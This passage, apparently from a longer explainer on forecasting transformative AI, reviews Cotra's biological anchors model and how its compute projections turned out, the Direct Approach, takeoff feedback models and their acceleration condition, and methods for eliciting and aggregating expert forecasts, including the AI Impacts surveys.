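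| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The anchors are an orderly way to spread a guess over thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, but the weights on them are Cotra's fairly personal judgement. For example, she put an 80% probability on the long-horizon anchor's compute or less being enough, though she could see how someone else might say one third.

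### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then projected how much effective compute a developer could buy. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects these projections and the reasons for them.

- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two years until 2040. In the long run it can't exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, a limit based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.
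- The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Epoch AI, in an explainer on the model, adds that Cotra expected this to level off after a millionfold improvement.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Cotra also limited the total gain, from about 100-fold for the cheapest anchors to 100,000-fold for evolution.

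In a 2022 update, Cotra expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10^27. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 is about 8 million times larger, or 23 doublings. Growth in spending adds half a doubling a year, cheaper hardware adds 0.4, and better algorithms add another half if they halve the compute required every two years. At 1.4 doublings a year, closing the gap would take about 16 years, which gives a rough estimate of 2041. Cotra's own median in 2022 was 2040.

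The full model repeats this calculation for the whole range of requirements. The 2020 version gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford the training run by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her median for transformative AI itself. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because regulation and other obstacles could cause delays, and its long-term probabilities were too low, because researchers would have time to find other routes to transformative AI.

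Changing the projections alone can shift the model's median by decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing her requirement. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. These projections moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090, with spending making the most difference.

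The superforecasters also expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million. According to the estimates Hadshar used, a developer had already exceeded that figure by 2023. The superforecasters made their forecasts two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date, but many started from costs at the time and multiplied them by a modest factor.

### How the projections turned out

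In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model using numbers from John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Davidson. Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the following years. He calculated that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew about 10.7-fold a year.

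GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is around 10^35, so the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes

12 / log 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Tripling annual growth moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Changing the requirement tenfold moves it by only 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under one year at the faster one. A threefold error in annual growth matters more than a tenfold error in the requirement because it compounds every year.

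But Cotra's anchors differ by much more than a factor of ten. This table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and gives the year when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if growth stayed constant.

| Anchor | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
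| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Alexander treats the choice between horizon anchors as minor compared with the effect of algorithmic progress, but the table only partly supports him. Moving from short to long horizons shifts the date by seven years at the faster rate and by 13 at the slower rate. The 13-year shift is larger than the ten-year shift that the growth error causes over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

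Even the 3.6 figure probably makes Cotra's forecast look better than it is. Constant growth at that rate would reach the medium-horizon requirement nine years before her 2050 median, because growth in her model slows after 2025 and some inputs eventually reach their limits.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Crox's comparison, Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a tripling. Using Epoch AI's figure instead raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and shortens the wait from 22 years to 13. Part of the remaining error came from developers training their models for longer, which Cotra had not modelled. Her projections for spending and hardware prices were close.

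Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was the OpenAI study of ImageNet that Davidson also used, which implies a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Her reasoning was that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody had a transformative model to optimise, and such a model might need progress on several separate problems.

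On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in this input, and the evidence accounts for the rest. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, with few improvements left to find. Progress was faster on the hardest tasks that AI systems could do.

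There are now several figures to choose from. The last column gives the time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude if physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for computation alone. (It happens to equal the 3.6 that Crox gives for Cotra's total.)

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Halving time | Gain per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, slowest assumption | 3.5 years | 1.2-fold | 19 |
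| Biological anchors, fastest assumption | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 17 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for ImageNet | 1.6 years | 1.5-fold | 16 |
| ImageNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.3 years | 1.7-fold | 15 |
| Epoch AI, published in 2022 | 0.75 years | 2.5-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI, used by Crox in 2025 | 0.63 years | 3-fold | 12 |

These six estimates are not directly comparable, because some are forecasts and the ImageNet figures concern a narrow task. If the rate depends on the task, a single number for effective compute is an approximation, and forecasters have to guess which task's rate would apply to AGI.

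### What the error shows about the method

Alexander thinks the structure of Cotra's model was broadly right. Cotra assumed that AI would improve mainly through more computation, that forecasters could express better algorithms as a multiple of that computation, and that both would grow smoothly. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's, it predicted AGI in 2030, about when many people now expect it. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, because correcting one or two inputs in a 2020 model would have produced an excellent forecast.

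The corrected model's agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because AGI has not arrived and none of these forecasts can yet be checked against an outcome. Some of the other forecasters were also influenced by Cotra's report or reused her figures. Observers have tested the supply side of her model, but little of her estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires. The exception is the lifetime anchor. At the observed rate of growth, effective compute passed that anchor's median in about 2025 without a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so the lower half of the anchor now looks unlikely.

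Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He saw no reason to think that the amount of computation done by brains or by evolution indicates how much an AI needs. He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant by changing AI research in a way that a steady rate of algorithmic progress would not capture. He thought that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then, so his forecast was earlier than Cotra's.

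Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but thinks Yudkowsky was wrong about the reason, because deep learning itself produced results sooner than Cotra expected. The main surprise since 2020 was test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that test-time compute was the kind of change he had in mind, because it let developers improve a system without a much larger training run, and Cotra's model only counted training. This part of the dispute depends mostly on how large a change has to be to count as a paradigm shift. Even without test-time compute, the scale of the training runs and the gains in training efficiency explain most of Cotra's ten-year error.

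The two sides also disagree about averaging the anchors. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing everything except the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. His opponents answer that a method that produces an estimate based on the nervous systems of worms is flawed, so its more sensible-looking estimates deserve suspicion too. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not when none of the estimates is related to that quantity.

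This is a fair criticism of the median. It applies less to the wide spread of the distribution, which reflects how little anyone knew about the requirement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, made a related defence in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is an unusually crude way to build transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. An earlier arrival would not refute such a forecast. However, readers who wanted to know whether to prepare for transformative AI by 2030 got a probability of only 8%.

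Alexander also discusses METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, using the time it takes a skilled person. Models have passed the point of doing tasks that take people seconds, and he concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out. This confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of training feedback, and the Dota program shows that it can be much shorter than the task. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people hours, which is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training goes a long way. (Developers have also trained recent models on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed.)

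The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even enough to simulate evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it turns this one into a date. But he credited nostalgebraist with noticing that the result depended on a few loosely estimated inputs, and that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers.

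Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the technical mistake that made the model overconfident. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for the growth rates. In the example above, a forecaster in 2020 who considered annual algorithmic gains of 1.3-fold and 3-fold equally likely would have given equal odds to the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closing in 2042 or in 2033.

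### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the requirement without relying on biology. Their *Direct Approach* uses scaling laws. These formulas are fitted to experiments and predict how a language model's errors shrink as training computation grows.

A language model predicts the next word in a text. Some of its error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model can't predict exactly what a person will write. The avoidable error measures how much the model's text differs from human text, and it determines how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the two apart.

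Each word gives the judge a little evidence, which accumulates in the same way as the evidence in the Bayes' rule example. Suppose the avoidable error is 0.01 nats per word (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Then each word adds an average of 0.01 to the logarithm of the judge's odds. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to reach 100 to 1 has to read about

ln 100 / 0.01 ≈ 460 words.

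With an avoidable error of 0.0001, the judge needs about 46,000 words to distinguish the model's text from human text. If an ideal judge can't distinguish a model's scientific papers from those of human experts over a whole paper, the model should be able to do the intellectual work of writing one. The forecaster therefore chooses a length and uses the scaling law to find the training computation at which the avoidable error is small enough that the judge can't distinguish the two within that length.

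The result is an upper bound, because a model might do excellent research in a style clearly different from a person's. It depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the range of the experiments it is based on, and on written text capturing the work that matters.

The chosen length greatly affects the estimate of how much computation is needed. If avoidable error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.15, roughly as published scaling laws imply, then making the error ten times smaller requires 10^(1/0.15), or about 5 million, times as much computation. A forecaster who chooses 50,000 words instead of 5,000 therefore raises the estimate by nearly seven orders of magnitude, about as much as moving from Cotra's short horizon to her long one. The Direct Approach doesn't rely on an analogy with brains, but the forecaster still has to judge how long a task a transformative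 model must handle.

Epoch AI also built an interactive forecast that combines this requirement with projections for investment, hardware prices and algorithms, all of which users can change. Epoch AI suggests treating the forecast's output as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation would predict. Sarma and colleagues note that the Direct Approach and biological anchors give substantially different dates even though both focus on computation.

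### When AI speeds up its own development

The forecasting model described so far takes growth in effective compute as an input. But AI systems can do AI research, and they may do more of it as they improve. Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds added this feedback to the model, which moved its median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

In Davidson's model, systems with more effective compute can automate a larger share of economic tasks, including research on algorithms and chips. That research increases effective compute, which allows more automation. An important input is the *effective FLOP gap*, the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate the most demanding cognitive tasks to that needed to automate an easier 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that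 can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

The feedback makes this much faster than steady growth would. Crossing an illustrative 10,000-fold gap would take seven years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about four at 10.7-fold.

*GATE* (2025), another model from Epoch AI, connects AI development to the whole economy. Automation raises output, and investors can spend part of the extra output on more computing power. The model needs a starting value for the share of tasks that AI already automates, and *GATE* uses 10%, based on two kinds of evidence. World spending on computation rose from nothing to about 0.1% of output by the 2000s, which corresponds to 10% of tasks in the model. Separately, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that the task content of production changed by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

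For the training requirement, however, *GATE* relies on Cotra, with a central value of 10^36.5 FLOP and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson used the same method for his requirement. Agreement between these three models is therefore weak evidence that any of them has the requirement right. Going from the bottom of *GATE*'s range to the top would take 14 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and eight at 10.7-fold.

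### The condition for acceleration

Whether the feedback speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly research gets harder. The growth equation behind Davidson's research-based prior needs one extra exponent to express this. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms and *S* the total research input. Then

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θS*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* is above 0 if each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The earlier equation is the case where *λ* = 1 and *β* = 1 − *φ*.

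Now suppose AI does all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth accelerates if

*r* = *λ*/*β* > 1.

For example, suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, so that *r* is 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 84% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next two take 0.84 and 0.71 years, and an infinite series of doublings would take only 6.3 years in total. Physical limits would stop the process long before that. If *β* is 1 instead, *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

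Researchers can estimate *r* from the past. If both *A* and *S* have been growing at steady rates, the right side of the equation must have stayed constant, so *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *S*. Suppose research input has doubled every year. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, then *r* is 1.6 and research would accelerate itself. With Cotra's estimate of 1.3-fold a year, *r* is only 0.4. The estimate of algorithmic progress, which caused most of the error in her forecast, also largely determines whether this model predicts an explosion.

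The choice of research input matters just as much. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. If that computing power grew as fast as training computation, at 3.6-fold (1.85 doublings) a year, using it as the input gives an *r* of about 0.86. Fixed hardware would then also prevent the feedback, because better algorithms would add researchers but no chips for their experiments. If researchers and experiments contribute equally, with *S* proportional to the square root of each, the condition becomes *r*/2 > 1, which an *r* of 1.6 would not meet.

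Models that let hardware grow, such as *GATE* and Davidson's, can produce acceleration under weaker conditions, because AI also helps pay for chips or design them. These feedback loops are slower because they require building factories.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress comes from investment in computation, the opposite of the assumption in the fixed-hardware case. This rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. They combine this assumption with the observation that both computation and METR's time horizon grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in computation.

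The same link would make effective compute more sensitive to a spending slowdown than in the earlier calculations. Suppose growth in physical computation falls to half its current rate on a logarithmic scale, from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute takes about 16 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it takes about 23 years, roughly the wait that Cotra's inputs originally gave.

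## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

Cotra weighted her biological anchors by her own judgement, and Davidson chose his first-trial probability in much the same way. A forecaster who doesn't want to depend on one person can ask a group of experts. *Elicitation* is a procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people in a form that a model can use. The forecaster has to choose the experts, define the target, ask for numbers, fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Some of these choices can move the forecast date by decades.

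### From one person's answers to a prior

In October 2023, AI Impacts, the group whose data on mathematical conjectures Davidson used, sent machine learning researchers a survey asking when AI would overtake people at everything. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, offered to pay them, and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of those they contacted.

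Survey respondents forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, consider what would be feasible whether or not anyone adopted it, and assume that science would continue without major disruption.

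A single date would not show how sure the researcher is, so the survey collected three points on a probability curve. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Suppose our researcher gives the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years.

A model may need a probability for some other date, such as ten years ahead. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a curve whose height at *t* years is proportional to

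*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*),

where *k* sets the shape and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter period. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17, the curve reaches 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53, which is very close to what the researcher said. It gives about a 24% chance within ten years, meaning by October 2033.

The 24% is now slightly out of date. The curve put about 5% on the first three years, which have passed without high-level machine intelligence, so the chance of it arriving by the same deadline is now (0.24 − 0.05)/0.95, or 20%. A forecaster could then update on progress since the survey, but not on progress before October 2023, because the researcher already knew about it.

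A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always match a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found some very poor fits. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method minimised the squared difference between probabilities, which treats this error as about as serious as confusing 50% with 60%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, which penalises the first error about 26 times as heavily as the second. Switching to log loss made almost no difference to the results for the whole survey, since most of the fits were already acceptable. It would matter more in a model that relied on one expert's view of unlikely outcomes.

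### Combining two answers

Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of AGI by some date and another gives 60%. The arithmetic mean is 35%. The geometric mean of odds starts by converting the probabilities to odds of 1/9 and 3/2. Their geometric mean is

√(1/9 × 3/2) ≈ 0.41,

and odds of 0.41 correspond to a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 29%.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the two experts is right and either is equally likely to be. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both experts are estimating the same thing with some error, and that the errors are about as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it.

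The two rules also react differently to new evidence. If the evidence is three times as likely when AGI is coming by the date as when it isn't, the experts move to 25% and 82%. The geometric mean is then 55%, whether the forecaster combines the answers before or after updating. The arithmetic mean is 53% if the experts update first and 62% if the forecaster combines first. For someone who accepts the reasoning behind the arithmetic mean, 62% is correct, because the evidence has also made the second expert more likely to be the one who is right, so the two should no longer have equal weight. Davidson reweighted his rules after each failure for the same reason.

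Adamczewski also shows that the geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to answers near zero. For answers of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, at 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. A single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. The geometric mean is therefore a good rule if people who give extreme answers have good reasons for them, and a bad one if they are overconfident.

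Many respondents in 2023 answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could use the geometric mean only after replacing the extreme answers with less extreme ones. When he raised all answers below 10% to 10% and lowered all those above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean gave roughly the same results as the arithmetic mean. Using the arithmetic mean on these data is therefore a bit like capping everyone's confidence at 90%, which seems excessive in a survey that explicitly asked for 10% and 90% dates.

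He chose the median, with little confidence that it was better. The median is convenient because it gives the same curve whether the forecaster combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability. Taking the mean of the years does not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When the survey asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

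### Protocols for small panels

A mass survey asks each person once, and the respondents never discuss their answers with each other. Several older methods question a smaller panel more thoroughly. These methods differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and in who produces the final number.

| Method | Contact between experts | How the final answer is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
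| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on one curve |
| IDEA | Discussion led by a facilitator | An average of private second answers |
| Cooke's method | Usually none on the answers themselves | An average weighted by test scores |

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously, see the other panellists' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three Delphi rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The 10% figure depends heavily on this definition, since an event could easily cause $100 billion in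 losses without killing anyone.

Anonymity in a Delphi panel lets junior experts disagree with senior ones without openly contradicting them. However, the panel's answers can converge either because the experts learned from each other's arguments or because they simply moved towards the median, and the final numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, starts with a written summary of the evidence and some training in probability. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, then a median and quartiles (the values that the truth has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below). The facilitator displays everyone's probability curves, and the experts explain their differences. They agree on a curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. No formula combines the answers, so a persuasive speaker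 can have a lot of influence, and the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts first answer privately. They then talk to share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way, but they do not need to agree. Each expert gives a second private answer, and the analyst averages these second answers. For a quantity, experts usually give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop experts from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side.

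Roger Cooke's *classical model* tests experts by having them answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, along with the real questions. For each one, an expert gives a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one answer fall below the range, nine between the bottom of the range and the median, nine between the median and the top, and one above the range.

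The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If *s* stands for the observed shares in the four intervals, *p* for the expected ones and *n* for the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2*n* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores 0.00014. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, which stops people from winning with uselessly wide ones, and usually drops anybody whose calibration is below a cut-off. Unless the second expert's ranges are thousands of times as informative, the first gets practically all the weight.

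Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. On a measure that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions, but performance weights gave forecasts about twice as informative. This is fairly good evidence for the method, although Cooke, who helped test it, also invented it.

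Suitable seed questions are hard to find for AGI. A forecaster could use next year's benchmark scores or the price of computing power, but someone could predict these well and have no idea when AGI will arrive. The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison had earned their status on other subjects, and they badly underestimated the cost of training runs. Weighting by performance assumes that skill carries over from the seed questions to the target, and nobody can check this for AGI yet.

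### What the surveys of AI researchers found

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. Almost all the questions in 2023 were the same as in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results are reasonably comparable. The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them.

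| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that drop, and a change of opinion accounts for the other 19. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which spanned the launch of ChatGPT.

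The last column is for "full automation of labour", which requires that for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. This definition also concerns feasibility, yet the two dates have been more than 50 years apart in every survey. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the questions differed in some other ways. Only respondents to the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Respondents to the other question first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest jobs to automate, they might well have given a later date.

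Forecasters have to decide how to use two such different answers. Adamczewski weighted them equally, reasoning that they answer the same question framed in two ways.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

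The 2110 date for occupations is his recalculation of the published 2116. He looked at seven papers that cited one or both of the survey's dates, and six of them gave only the date for tasks, 2047. However, 2073 is an average across two groups who answered differently worded questions, so it may not match what anyone believes.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also surveys a panel of experts every month, including computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, Portfolio reports, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts, but the median expert expects much less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. A forecast for 2030 can be checked within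 a few years, unlike a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The AI Impacts survey asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach a given probability of having arrived. It asked the other half for the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The choice of question should make no difference, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer 20 years when given the probability and 50% when given the date.

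In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20. Those who were asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. Using fitted curves, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The survey assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so the difference comes from how the question was asked. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022.

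The effect is stranger for full automation of labour. The group that named dates put a 10% chance at 40 years. The group that gave probabilities had similar estimates, with a 2% chance at 20 years and 10% at 50. But the first group put a 50% chance at 70 years, so its members expected the probability to rise very quickly after the first few decades.

The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the curves from both versions. This is a reasonable compromise, but it hides how a trivial change in wording doubles the wait. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, and that seems about right for many of the respondents. A forecaster who uses the survey as a prior should at least run the model with both versions. A facilitator in a SHELF or IDEA session can also ask the same expert both questions, point out the contradiction and let the expert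 decide which answer to change.

Examples in a question can have an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown this.

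*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a question that describes several scenarios for 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer, compresses years of research into days and finds new cures for cancer. The post argues that the wording of the question matters a great deal if the institute presents such results as probabilities. It is also hard to assign a probability to a scenario with four parts, since an AI that outcompeted every software engineer but found no new cures for cancer would fit it only partly.

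### What AI researchers are expert in

AI researchers know what current systems can do, which methods have failed and what their colleagues are trying next. That knowledge helps with questions about the next few years of their own field. A date for AGI also depends on investment, chip production, regulation and how hard the unsolved problems turn out to be. Grace and colleagues say plainly that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of these other factors. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. (The record of expert forecasts that have already come due is a separate question, and a later section covers it.)

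The respondents' answers also fit together badly. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years closer between 2016 and 2023, but of the 18 individual tasks in the 2016 survey, the forecasts for 15 moved later and three moved earlier. It's hard to see how machines could be further from doing most of the specific tasks and closer to doing all of them. Respondents also estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate gives human-level performance in a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years they gave for every task but far below the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

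Experts disagree so much that the choice of experts can decide the result. For 2048, the middle half of the curves in Adamczewski's combined analysis ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance, so a small panel drawn from one end of that range would produce a very different prior from one drawn from the other. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that the December 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from these companies, because their employers now publish less at the conferences and journals where AI Impacts finds its respondents. One reason to include company researchers is that they have seen unreleased systems. But their careers and shares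 depend on AI succeeding, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to join such companies.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case from an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. The wording, answer format and date all differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the kind of person who attends a talk on AI risk. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. They found no sign that non-response had caused a large bias, but this is hard to confirm when 85% of those invited did not take part.

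### Whether agreement counts as evidence

Suppose everyone starts with a 10% prior for AGI by some date, and two experts each move to 30% after looking at the evidence. If they looked at the same evidence, a forecaster who trusts them should also say 30%. If their evidence was independent, the forecaster should apply both updates. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so two such updates take them from 1/9 to about 1.65, a probability of 62%. This is higher than either expert's answer, so no average of the two could produce it. The correct answer depends on how much the experts' information overlaps, which surveys rarely measure.

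Shared information also limits what a large sample can do. If *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent experts. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence. If the correlation was only 0.1 (an invented figure), they were worth about ten independent experts, and a million more respondents would not have raised the number above ten. The published confidence interval around the average curve is narrow because the sample is large. It measures how well the survey captured average opinion, and average opinion could still be decades out.

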